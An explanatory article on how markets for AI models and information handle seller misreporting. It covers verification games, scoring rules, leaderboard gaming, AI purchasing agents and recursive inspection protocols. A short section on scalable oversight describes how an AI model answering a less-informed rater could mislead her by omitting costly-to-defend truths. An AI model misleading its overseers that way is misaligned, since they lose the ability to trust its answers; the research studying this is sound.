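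Weight matching is also poor at blending finished networks that have learned different things. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) merged image classifiers trained on different data, and weight matching did worse than plain averaging every time. Their method instead orders the units so that each network's signals interfere as little as possible with the other's, then adds the weights. In one test, where each network had learned five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the merged network was right 83.25% of the time, compared with 79.51% for averaging the two networks' outputs. A trade has most to offer when each company's network has learned something the other's lacks, but Ito and colleagues have so far tried their method only on small image models.

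Buyers can also use several models without blending them. In *Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025), the buyer averages the models' predictions, and sellers may deliberately offer biased models to keep competitors out or raise their profits. *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets* (2026) proposes coordinating many providers' models as a team of specialists.

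Some researchers are trying to stop people from merging model weights without permission. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, alter a model so that merging it cuts the merged model's accuracy by up to 90%, while the altered model alone loses less than 1.5%. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) builds similar protection into training. A seller could use such methods to let a buyer run a model but not merge it, although the buyer would still have a working model.

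### Whose validation data?

Huang and colleagues assume that the broker has error-free examples of both companies' tasks. In the image tests, they gave it the full dataset, which was more than either company had. A real broker with that much data could train a good model itself, but Huang and colleagues argue that a broker would need much less in practice.

If the companies' tasks differ, a broker that uses a shared validation set can recommend a trade that harms both. Suppose each model has a single weight, and its error is the square of its distance from the ideal weight, which is 0 for A's task and 10 for B's. A's weight is 2 and B's is 9. The broker averages each model's errors on the two tasks and gets 34 for A's model and 41 for B's. The best blend has a weight of 5 and an average error of 25, so the broker reports gains of 9 for A and 16 for B. But if both companies buy the blend,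 A's error on its own task rises from 4 to 25, and B's rises from 1 to 25.

Huang and colleagues found, in a simulation with linear models, that a company could gain by trading with one whose task was quite different, though it gained most when the tasks were similar. To be safe, the broker could test each buyer's blend on examples from that buyer. It should also choose α on some of those examples and measure the gain on the rest, so that a lucky choice of α doesn't make worthless weights look useful.

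### A broker who could keep the models

The broker in this market receives every company's weights. Huang and colleagues admit that a dishonest one could use the models itself, misreport gains or engage in front-running, which means using its knowledge of clients' plans to trade ahead of them. They reply that every market needs reliable middlemen, and that stockbrokers and escrow companies handle huge sums. But unlike a stockbroker, who no longer has a share after delivering it, a broker of weights could deliver a model, keep a copy and blend it with its other clients' models without any of them finding anything missing.

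*LLM eBay* (2026), a proposed marketplace for language models adapted to particular styles, also assumes that the platform has no interests of its own. *FL-Market* (2021), by Zheng, Cao and colleagues, is designed to require less trust in the broker. Data owners add noise to the updates they send, to limit what the broker can learn about their data. More noise protects the data better but makes the model less accurate.

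*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) considers trusted third parties "rarely practical" for checking secret models, and instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes how a seller could prove a model's accuracy this way. The seller first publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to that model. It then runs the model on the test examples and sends the buyer the answers, with a proof that they came from those weights. The buyer checks the proof, scores the answers and pays if the accuracy reaches an agreed target.

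This removes the broker and prevents the seller from answering by hand. If the seller sees the examples only after publishing the fingerprint, it cannot train the model on them either. But the proof covers only the seller's model, and the buyer in Huang and colleagues' setup needs to know how well a blend of the two companies' models would work. To calculate that, someone has to combine both companies' weights.

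## Two checks on sellers who misdescribe a model

A buyer who wants one finished model, not a blend, mainly needs to know whether it is as good as the seller says. Workado, an American company, advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the model behind it worked well only on academic writing. On other AI-written text it was right about 53% of the time, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado settled, and the FTC's final order, issued after customers had already paid, forbids it to advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

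A customer could have found the problem by testing the detector on twenty pieces of AI-written marketing copy. A detector that is right 98% of the time gets at least 18 of 20 right in more than 99 tests out of 100, while one that is right 53% of the time does so about once in 2,000 tests. Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch, and a buyer who tests for them will make mistakes.

### Testing the delivered model before paying

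Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, study a market in which buyers can run such a test. Trade has three stages:

1. The seller publishes a list of models, with a price and a stated accuracy for each.
2. The buyer orders one of the models or none.
3. The seller chooses which model to deliver, and it may be worse than the one ordered. At the same time, the buyer decides whether to test the delivery on its own examples and what pass mark to set. A buyer who tests pays only if the model passes.

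Suppose the buyer has *T* test examples and requires at least θ right answers. A model that is right with probability α on each example passes with probability

δ = Σ C(*T*, *i*) × α^*i* × (1 − α)^(*T* − *i*), summed from *i* = θ to *i* = *T*

C(*T*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *T* answers are right, so each term is the probability of exactly *i* right answers.

A seller might promise a model that is right 90% of the time and deliver one that is right 80% of the time. The buyer tests the delivered model on 100 examples and accepts it if it gets at least 87 right. The 90% model passes with probability 0.88 and the 80% model with probability 0.05. The buyer therefore catches nearly every false delivery but rejects an honest seller's model about one time in eight. With a pass mark of 83, the buyer would reject an honest seller's model only about one time in a hundred,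 but the 80% model would pass 27% of the time.

### Why sellers cheat some of the time

Suppose the good model is worth 200 to the buyer and the cheap one 50. The seller lists them at 120 and 40. Each sale costs her 40 for the good model and 10 for the cheap one. In Li and colleagues' market, these costs are payments to the people whose data trained the model, so they come with every sale and are higher for models trained on more data. Testing costs the buyer 5.

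If the buyer never tests, the seller will send the cheap model every time, because she earns 110 per sale instead of 80. If the buyer always tests, with a pass mark of 83, sending the cheap model earns her only about 30 on average, so she will be honest. But if she is always honest, the buyer is wasting 5 on every test and should stop. No pair of fixed strategies is stable, so in equilibrium the seller cheats on some orders and the buyer tests some deliveries.

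The seller cheats just often enough to leave the buyer indifferent between testing and not testing. When she cheats, a test saves the buyer 70 (the price minus what the cheap model is worth) if the model fails. When she is honest, a test loses the buyer 80 if the good model fails by bad luck. Write A for the probability that the good model passes and B for the probability that the cheap one does. The share of orders on which the seller cheats is

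((1 − A) × 80 + 5) / ((1 − B) × 70 + (1 − A) × 80)

With a pass mark of 83, the seller cheats on 11% of orders. The buyer tests 38% of deliveries, which leaves the seller indifferent between cheating and honesty. Raising the pass mark to 87 would increase cheating to 19% of orders, because the test would reject so many good models that the buyer would rather not test until cheating became that common.

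The table shows how cheating changes with the test, when the buyer chooses the best pass mark for each.

| Test examples | Cost of testing | Best pass mark | Orders on which the seller cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 26% |
| 100 | 5 | 83 | 11% |
| 100 | 15 | 85 | 28% |
| A test that never errs | 5 | – | 7% |

Testing on more examples reduces cheating, and a higher cost of testing increases it, which matches the general result of Li and colleagues. Some cheating persists even with a perfect test, because buyers would stop paying for tests if no seller cheated, and sellers could then cheat undetected.

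In the case with 100 examples and a cost of 5, the seller earns about 79.7 per order, slightly less than the 80 she would earn if buyers could see the model's quality. The buyer expects to gain 63 instead of 80, and would pay at most about 194 for the good model instead of 200. Li and colleagues conclude that both sides would benefit from cheaper and more accurate tests.

Li and colleagues trained five image classifiers on between 10,000 and 50,000 pictures each and calculated what buyers and sellers would earn from trading them. If testing was free, a buyer with 300 test pictures would earn nearly as much as one who knew the quality in advance. They assumed the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, and no real trades took place.

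### When the buyer has no reason to test

A test deters cheating only if the buyer would reject a model that failed it. Li and colleagues give an example they call the trading trap. A cheap model is worth 11 to the buyer and is priced at 9, and a good one is worth 1,000 and is priced at 10. Testing is almost free, but a buyer who orders the good model and receives the cheap one still gains 1 by paying, so it would accept either. The seller knows this and always sends the cheap one. The buyer therefore does best to order the cheap model and gain 2, although it would gain 990 from an honest sale of the good one.

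The good model is too cheap in this example. If the seller charged 100 for it, the buyer would refuse to pay that much for a model worth 11, so the threat of a test would be credible. For the same reason, a higher price can leave a buyer better off. In the earlier example, the model is worth 200 and a test costs 5. At a price of 60, the buyer can overpay by at most 10, so it has little reason to test. The seller cheats on 72% of orders, and the buyer expects to gain 32. At a price of 80, the buyer can overpay by 30, so it has more reason to test. The seller cheats on 27% of orders, and the buyer expects to gain 80.

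Tests also fail when the promised model and the substitute are too similar. Li and colleagues argue that a seller who cheats will always send the worst model on her list, because each further gain in accuracy takes much more training data than the last. Their own classifiers cast doubt on this. The best is right 95.29% of the time and costs the seller 500 per sale, and the next best is right 94.97% of the time and costs 400. In one experiment the best model sells for 550, so sending the next best instead would triple the seller's profit from 50 to 150. On 300 test pictures the substitute would make only about one more mistake on average, which a buyer could not reliably detect, so the seller would have little reason to deliver the best model.

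### Hiding the order

A seller who knows what the buyer ordered can choose a substitute based on that order. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether buyers would be better off if the seller had to decide what to deliver without seeing the order. Some laws might push markets in that direction, such as America's Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts price discrimination.

They found that hiding the order helped neither side. If the seller always sends the good model, the buyer has no need to test it. If she always sends the cheap one, the buyer should not order the good one. Either way the buyer never tests, so the seller always sends the cheap model, and the buyer orders only that model. In the example, the buyer would pay 40 for the cheap model and gain 10, and the seller would earn 30.

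This argument leaves out a seller who cheats only some of the time. Even with orders hidden, she can plan to cheat on 11% of orders for the good model, and the buyer can plan to test 38% of deliveries. As before, neither would gain by changing these rates, so trade in the good model could continue. Hiding the order would still help neither side, but it need not do the damage that Li and colleagues describe.

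### Who holds the model during the test

Li and colleagues assume that a buyer who rejects a model gets no use from it. But a buyer with the weights on its own computers could report that a good model failed, keep using it and gain 200 instead of 80.

The seller could instead run the model on a test page, as Li and colleagues suggest, but she could answer with the good model and deliver the worse one. An honest broker, or a published fingerprint of the weights with a proof that the answers came from them, would guard against both tricks. If the seller still hosts the model after the sale, she can also change it.

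### Paying more for a better result

A buyer can vary the payment with the quality of what the seller delivers. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, consider firms that charge for generated text by length and could secretly use a cheaper model. They propose paying according to a score for the text, and work out the lowest payments that make it worthwhile for a firm to use the better model.

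Suppose the good model costs the seller 30 more per sale than the cheap one. She collects a bonus if the delivered model gets at least 87 of 100 test examples right, which happens with probability 0.876 for the good model and 0.047 for the cheap one. The bonus must be at least 30 / (0.876 − 0.047), or about 36, for delivering the good model to be at least as profitable as delivering the cheap one. With that minimum bonus, an honest seller collects about 32 on average. If the bonus depended on a single test example, which the good model gets right 90% of the time and the cheap one 80%, it would have to be at least 30 / (0.9 − 0.8) = 300, and an honest seller would collect 270 on average.

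Saig and colleagues prove that the cheapest contracts of this kind are the best statistical tests, multiplied by a sum of money. The cost depends on how well the test separates the models, not on how hard the task is. When they compared two sets of programming problems using three sizes of the same language model, the easier set needed larger payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. When the buyer knew only an upper limit on the seller's costs, payments rose by about 15% on both sets.

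For conversation, where another AI model scored answers from 1 to 10, the contracts with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a standard rate for most and extra for the best. But Saig and colleagues assume that buyer and seller both know in advance how often each model will earn each score, which a buyer would not know about a model nobody has sold before.

### Scoring the seller's own claim

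In Li and colleagues' design, the buyer checks a single number, accuracy. *LLM eBay* proposes a marketplace for language models adapted to particular styles. The marketplace requires the seller to describe her model and adjusts her pay according to how well the description fits. Buyers want to train a model on their own writing, which takes less training if the model already writes in a similar way.

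A program converts text into a list of numbers so that texts in similar styles have similar lists. The test of this idea used three language models, with 12 starting points for each. The number of training steps a model needed rose roughly in line with the square of the distance between its starting style and the target. Squared distance explained at least 91% of the variation in steps for each model.

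The seller submits her model, a price and a claimed style. The platform runs the model on prompts it keeps secret and measures the style of the output. It then publishes the average of the claimed and measured styles, and each buyer chooses the model that seems to save it the most after paying the price. For each sale the seller receives

*p* + λ × *p* × max(2 × (claim · measured) − |claim|², −δ)

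where *p* is the price and λ sets how much the score counts. The dot product (claim · measured) multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and |claim|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the claim. The floor, −δ, limits how much a bad score can cost the seller.

This is a scoring rule, a payment formula under which a truthful report earns the highest expected score. If the measurement is right on average and we ignore the floor, the expected score is |true style|² minus the squared distance between the claim and the true style, so any false claim lowers it.

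In this example, the price is 10, the cost per sale is 2, λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2. For simplicity, a style is two numbers, and the platform measures it exactly. The model's true style is (1, 0), but many buyers want (0.6, 0.8), so the seller is tempted to claim that instead.

| Claim | Score | Payment per sale | Profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 10 + 6 × 1 = 16 | 14 |
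| (0.6, 0.8), a lie | 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 | 10 + 6 × 0.2 = 11.2 | 9.2 |

The lie is profitable only if it raises sales by more than 52%, since 14 / 9.2 is about 1.52. It will attract some buyers, because the platform publishes the average of the claim and the measurement, (0.8, 0.4). A buyer who wants (0.6, 0.8) sees a squared distance of 0.2 when the true value is 0.8, and so expects a quarter of the training actually needed. Publishing only the measured style would prevent the claim from misleading anyone, but averaging in the claim halves the effect of measurement errors when sellers are honest. *LLM eBay* fixes the two weights at one half each without testing other values.

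*LLM eBay* proves that honesty is the seller's best choice exactly when no lie gains more from extra sales than it loses in score. Whether this holds depends on the buyers. The penalty grows with the square of the lie, so small lies are barely penalised. A claim at a distance of 0.1 from the truth loses the seller 0.06 per sale, which a half-percent rise in sales would offset. The rule can therefore discourage large lies without stopping sellers from shading their claims slightly towards popular styles.

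The floor also limits the penalty for huge lies. A seller who claimed (−1, 0), the opposite of the truth, would score −3 without the floor. With it, she scores −0.2 and still earns 6.8 per sale. Any lie, however large, would earn her more than the truth if it more than doubled her sales. *LLM eBay* includes the floor to protect honest sellers from unlucky measurements, and acknowledges that the floor also limits punishment.

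### What the simulation found and what real training found

The largest reported gains come from a simulation with 50 sellers and 500 buyers, repeated 20 times. Two in five sellers exaggerated by moving their claimed style three-quarters of the way towards a randomly chosen buyer's style. Claim error is the average distance between claimed and true styles. Ideal welfare is the total buyers would save if they could see every model's true style.

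| | Claim error | Share of ideal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.424 | 85.5% |
| Platform measures style, flat payment | 0.147 | 93.6% |
| Platform measures style, payment by score | 0.015 | 96.3% |

The simulated sellers do not choose their claims, so the fall in claim error does not show that the scoring rule makes sellers honest. A formula reduces their exaggeration as the score's weight, λ, rises. At λ = 0.6, sellers move 23% of the way towards the buyer's style instead of 75%. In a separate set of runs that varied λ, the claim error was already 0.014 when the score had no weight.

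Most of the welfare gain also came from measuring the models. In a comparison that removed only the scoring, welfare was 95.9% of the ideal, so paying by score added 0.4 percentage points. *LLM eBay* calculates that an honest seller's score would hit the floor fewer than three times in 100,000, yet about a third of the simulated sellers lost money without the floor. Measurement error alone cannot explain both figures.

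A smaller experiment measured the effect on real training. It used two small language models and a catalogue of eight adapted versions of each, trained on different kinds of text. The buyers' tasks were answering medical questions, writing business emails and replying to technical support requests. Each buyer trained its chosen model on its own data until the model's errors fell to a set level. Two models, three tasks and five repeats gave 30 comparisons.

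Models that the platform's method chose needed 366 training steps on average, compared with 400 for models that buyers chose from sellers' claims alone. That is 8.5% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 15.9%. Final quality was almost the same.

Always choosing the best model in the catalogue would have taken about 351 steps, so even perfect information would have saved only about 12%. Using measured styles without scoring took about 380 steps. *LLM eBay* presents these measured savings, not the simulated ones, as its main evidence of practical benefit. But no real seller decided what to claim or received any money, so the experiment tested the platform's choices and not the effect of the payments on sellers' honesty.

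The measurement needs enough prompts to be useful. A check on the same real models compared the platform's choice with the choice it would have made from the sellers' own training data. The two choices matched in 7 of 30 cases with 5 prompts per model, in 20 cases with 20 prompts, and in 23 cases with 25 prompts.

### Tuning a model to a hidden test

The scoring rule compares a claim with a measurement, so it works only if the measurement reflects the model's true style. A seller could train her model to write in the popular style on the sort of prompts the platform uses, without changing what the model is worth to a buyer. In the example, the measured style would become (0.6, 0.8), matching her false claim. She would score 1 and earn 14 per sale, as much as she would by telling the truth, and the published style would be entirely false.

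*LLM eBay* simulated this attack. The market kept 95.1% of ideal welfare when sellers could shift the measurement slightly and 80.6% when they could shift it more. When sellers fully controlled the measurement, the market kept 68.9%, which is less than the 85.5% it kept in the main simulation with no checks.

Leaked prompts cause similar damage. When the leak affected a quarter of the measurement or less, welfare stayed above 96% of the ideal, but when it affected three-quarters, welfare fell to 61%. *LLM eBay* recommends using fresh prompts each time and different prompts for different sellers.

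Fresh prompts may not be enough, because a seller can tune a model to the kind of question without knowing the exact questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Arena users write new questions every day, but when the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The big companies had far more of this data than others, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it.

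Singh and colleagues also found that the site let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, though the team also tested the effect by submitting private versions themselves.

Repeated attempts would undermine Li and colleagues' test in the same way. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of reaching the pass mark of 87. If a seller could submit 27 equally accurate versions, each tested on fresh examples, the chance that at least one passed would be about 73%. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions, perhaps three at a time. A marketplace could apply both rules to sellers.

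### Sellers who work together, and who pays the bonus

The proof in *LLM eBay* covers one seller lying alone. In simulation, the market kept 95.4% of ideal welfare when a tenth of the sellers coordinated their claims, and 85.7% when half of the sellers did.

A seller could also collude with a buyer, or pretend to be one. In the example, a buyer pays 10 and an honest seller receives 16, so the platform must supply the other 6. *LLM eBay* does not model where that money comes from. A seller with a second account could buy her own model, pay 10, receive 16, cover the cost of 2 and keep 4 each time.

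The platform could stop this by charging sellers a fee of 6 per sale, or 60% of the price. Lying would also be less attractive, since an honest seller would earn 8 and a lying one 3.2. But honest sellers would risk being hurt by an unlucky measurement. In the main simulation, prices were only 15% above the cost of a sale. With a 60% fee and the simulation's level of measurement error, about 23% of honest sellers would lose money.

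The platform's score in *LLM eBay* measures only style. It would not reveal that a seller had misdescribed a model's accuracy, that the model contained a hidden backdoor or that the seller had no right to sell it.

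## AI agents that inspect documents and forget them

A platform can measure a model's writing style and publish the result without giving the model away. Documents are harder to test from outside because their value is usually in their words, which somebody has to read. Unlike a human reader, a language model can come close to forgetting what it has read. Reading a document does not change the model's weights, so nothing of the document remains in the model once the program running it deletes the document from its input.

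### How the Information Bazaar works

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, used this property to build a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, where AI agents trade for buyers and sellers. A purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer gives its agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts them on a bulletin board.
2. The sellers' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes. Each quote contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how closely it matches the question.
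3. The buyer's agent reads the most promising passages and decides which to buy.
4. The sellers of those passages receive their price, and the market erases the other passages from the agent's memory.
5. The agent drafts an answer from what it bought. If the answer has gaps, the agent posts follow-up questions and buys again, until it has no more questions, runs out of money or reaches a set limit.
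6. The agent uses what it learned from the follow-ups to improve the original answer, which it gives to the buyer.

The buyer never sees a passage it has not paid for, so sellers can show the agent whole passages instead of titles or extracts.

### The 2024 experiment

Rahaman and colleagues filled the market with 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. Each paper belonged to the institutions of its first and last authors. The researchers set prices with a formula based on citation counts. Prices averaged about 10 dollars of pretend money per passage and went up to 100. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote questions that particular passages could answer, and the researchers kept the best 110.

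They first tested how well GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose among three passages, one known to answer the question and two merely related to it. When the models could read the passages instead of only the titles of the paper and section, GPT-4 bought only the right passage about 17% more often, Llama 2 about 18% and GPT-3.5 about 5%.

The researchers then ran the whole market with Llama 2 as the buyer's agent and budgets from 10 to 200 dollars. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its judgments into chess-style ratings. Agents with larger budgets gave better answers. For the same amount spent, agents that could read documents before buying also tended to give better answers than agents that saw only titles. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about 50 dollars.

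GPT-4's verdicts are weaker evidence than a check against known facts. GPT-4 also saw a reference answer when judging, which it could have written itself without any documents, so it may have favoured answers that matched its own opinions. Two people checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other. The questions also favoured the market, since each came from a passage that was on sale. A real buyer will sometimes ask a question that nothing on sale can answer, and the agent should then buy nothing.

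Rahaman and colleagues also offer a proof that inspection never lowers the buyer's expected benefit, but the proof assumes that reading a passage can only make it more attractive. Much of the benefit of inspection comes from finding out that a passage is useless. In their experiment, for example, GPT-4 made the mistake of buying only a wrong passage about 15% less often when it could read passages before buying. The standard theory of the value of information better supports their conclusion, at least for a buyer who reasons correctly about what it reads.

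The models did not always do that, as their purchases in four tests show:

| Test | What a careful buyer would do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewordings of one passage at the same price | Buy one at most | GPT-4 and Llama 2 did so; GPT-3.5 often failed to |
| The same, with one priced higher | Never buy the dearer one | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes than GPT-4 |
| The right passage becomes very cheap | Buy it more readily | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so; Llama 2 tended to avoid it |
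| Three passages in each of six orders | Ignore the order | Llama 2 favoured the last, GPT-3.5 avoided the first, and GPT-4 slightly avoided the last |

Llama 2 may have taken a low price as a sign of low quality, as human shoppers sometimes do. The weaker models chose better when told to write out an argument between two characters, one who wanted the best information and one who wanted to limit spending. GPT-3.5 stopped buying duplicates at equal prices when it did this.

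### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar study is *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents must pay for passages before reading them. A passage costs 0, 1 or 4 units, depending on how hard its website is to access. The agent picks a price level, receives the best-matching passage at that level, then either buys another or answers.

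Wu and colleagues gave two small models a budget of 20 units per question. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B spent 0.5 units on average and scored 49.9 out of 100, while Llama-3.1-8B spent 13.5 and scored 46.8. On 100 medical questions, raising the budget to 30 increased the Llama agent's spending from 18.4 to 27.0 units, but its score went from 60 to 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra spending brought no measurable improvement, much as in the Bazaar when agents could see only titles. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, which may judge better when to stop spending.

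*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over a sale in which one side knew more than the other. With all five, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the gains, although standard theory predicts that it will get the larger share. Agents in the Bazaar didn't have to bargain over what they had read, because its sellers post fixed prices.

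### Why reading does not settle a document's worth

An agent that has read a passage often can't tell whether it is right. Suppose the shop from the first section sends an agent to read a forecast, and the forecast is "demand will be low". The agent can't tell from those words whether they came from the good forecaster or the coin-flipper. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it will pay either of them up to 17.7, although the forecast would be worth 37.1 if the agent knew it came from the good forecaster.

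Leaving something out can be as misleading as guessing. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who must state the probability of an event. The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so it does best to state what it believes. Its initial estimate is 0.1. A seller knows a claim that would raise the estimate to 0.4, and context that would then lower it to 0.2.

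If information moves the buyer's probability from *p* to *q*, the buyer will estimate the gain as

*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The buyer's average gain is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.311, for the claim alone, and 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044, for the claim with its correction. A seller whose pay depends on how valuable the information looks will therefore sell the claim and withhold the correction. (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the gains with ln(0.4/0.1) and ln(0.2/0.1), but the buyer gains those amounts only if the event happens. The averages here follow from their general formula.)

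The claim alone does harm. Given everything the seller knows, the event has a probability of 0.2, and a buyer who states 0.4 can expect to score 0.047 less than one who stayed at 0.1. So the buyer would pay up to 0.311 for a claim that leaves it worse off, even though the agent read the whole claim and nothing in it was false.

A shrewd buyer could infer what the seller left out. In this example, the context could instead have raised the probability to 0.5. A seller with that context would show it, because the buyer would then value the package at 0.511. So if the buyer knows that the seller has the context but has not shown it, the buyer should conclude that it is unfavourable and state 0.2. As with free samples, this inference fails when the buyer does not know what else the seller has, which is usually the case for someone buying information.

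### Asking the market about its own offers

A third party could sell the missing context. Once the buyer has the claim, the correction would improve its expected score by 0.092, twice what the claim and the correction together were worth at the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol gives such sellers a way in before the buyer has paid for the claim:

1. The buyer posts a decision, and sellers offer information that bears on it.
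2. The buyer's agent reads the offers. Choosing among them is also a decision, so the agent posts that too, and sellers offer information about the offers, such as a correction or the seller's past record.
3. The agent repeats this down to a depth fixed in advance.
4. At the deepest level the agent can see every offer made so far. It buys what it needs from that level, and the system erases the rest of that level's offers.
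5. The agent moves up one level and chooses among the offers there, with the help of everything it bought below. It continues until it has dealt with the first set of offers.
6. The buyer makes the original decision using only the information the agent bought.

Suppose the claim costs 0.1 and the correction 0.01. An agent with no second level would buy the claim. With a second level, the agent sees the claim and the correction together. It buys the correction, because otherwise it would forget the correction before deciding on the claim. It then finds the claim overpriced and doesn't buy it.

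The agent keeps the information it bought at the deeper levels, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use an example about food to show why. A diner can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best and raw ones are toxic. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. At the second level, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used that fact only to choose between the first two offers and then forgot it, the diner would know that legumes are toxic and settle for rice. In the recursive protocol, the diner learns about boiling and eats boiled legumes.

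They prove that a buyer who does not yet know what the sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which each decision relies only on information the buyer paid for. Some purchases may still look unwise afterwards, because with hindsight it is always cheaper to buy only the final answer and skip whatever helped to choose it.

The proof leaves two large gaps for anyone running such a market. It does not show that sellers will offer corrections, because it only compares protocols that face the same offers. In the example, someone must know the correction, notice the claim and expect to earn enough from 0.01 to bother. The proof also assumes that the buyer updates its beliefs perfectly, whereas the order of the passages swayed the Bazaar's agents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have written server software that runs the protocol and suggest using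 it for product inspections and online fact-checking, but they report no experiment with it.

### Judging an AI's answers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh apply the same reasoning to training AI models. Companies often train a model by having people rate its answers. If the model has more information than the rater, its answers can mislead her, just as the claim misled the buyer. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a model scalable oversight.

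The recursive protocol suits information that sellers already have, but a model has to generate its answers at some cost. In the version proposed for this case, copies of the model take turns. The first gives an answer, and each later copy may add to it, until one expects no reward for adding more. With all the information in hand, the rater then works out what she would have decided after each contribution. Each copy's reward is the improvement it made to her decision, minus the cost of the information.

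In the example, if the first copy gives only the claim and a second copy adds the correction, the first receives −0.047 and the second receives 0.092. If the first copy gives both, it receives 0.044. The first copy therefore does best to include the correction from the start, although a rater who saw only the claim would have scored it higher.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium only the first copy contributes anything. It picks the answer that looks most valuable to the rater among those that no later copy could profitably add to, which is not always the most accurate one. Suppose option 1 is better than option 2. The evidence for option 1 is cheap, and so is a misleading rebuttal, but answering the rebuttal costs 100. The first copy expects the rebuttal and knows that a defence would cost too much, so it says nothing, and the rater chooses option 2. They hope to prove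 a limit on how bad the outcome can be, based on the cost of defending the truth, but have not done so.

### What a party gains by forgetting

Buyers in the Bazaar gain from being able to forget because sellers would otherwise show them nothing. Schlegel and Sun study this benefit with an imaginary pill that permanently erases chosen memories. Everyone can see who has taken it.

The pill makes the sale possible. The KGB gives the money to an intermediary and holds the agent while it checks the names. If the KGB likes the list, the agent keeps the money and leaves. Otherwise, the officers who read the list take the pill, and the agent arranges for the intermediary to return the money. The agent can also take the pill, which assures the KGB that he will not sell the list to anyone else.

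Forgetting protects a seller only if the buyer cannot act on the information before forgetting it. The KGB, for example, could arrest the people on the list before anyone takes the pill. An AI agent that can only buy or refuse meets this condition much better than an intelligence service does.

Sellers can also gain by forgetting. Schlegel and Sun describe a pharmacist who sells the same product to the same customer on two successive days. The product is worth the same amount to the customer each day, and the pharmacist knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the pharmacist remembers the first day, a purchase shows that the customer values the product highly, and the price goes up. The customer foresees this and holds back. In equilibrium, the pharmacist charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the product at 0.6 or more buy it. The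 price on the second day is 0.6 for those who bought and 0.3 for those who did not. The pharmacist earns

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

A pharmacist who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 each day. Half of customers buy on both days, so the pharmacist earns an average of 0.5 per customer over the two days. Customers must be sure that the pharmacist will forget, or buying on the first day will still seem risky to them.

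Online sellers face a version of this choice. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) describes an agent that sets the prices AI companies' crawlers pay to read a publisher's articles. The agent's only feedback is whether a crawler bought at the posted price. A crawler's owner who expected each purchase to raise the next price would have the same reason as the pharmacist's customer to hold back.

Forgetting also protects a bargainer from pressure. In another example, a carpet seller asks 10,000 dollars for a rug he values at 2,000, and the buyer, who would pay up to 12,000, offers 4,000. Each pretends to be too stubborn to move, and they waste time until one gives in. If the seller sees the buyer take a pill that makes her forget how long they have been bargaining, he knows that holding out will not make her give in. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which he accepts 4,000, so she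 gains at his expense, though both avoid the delay.

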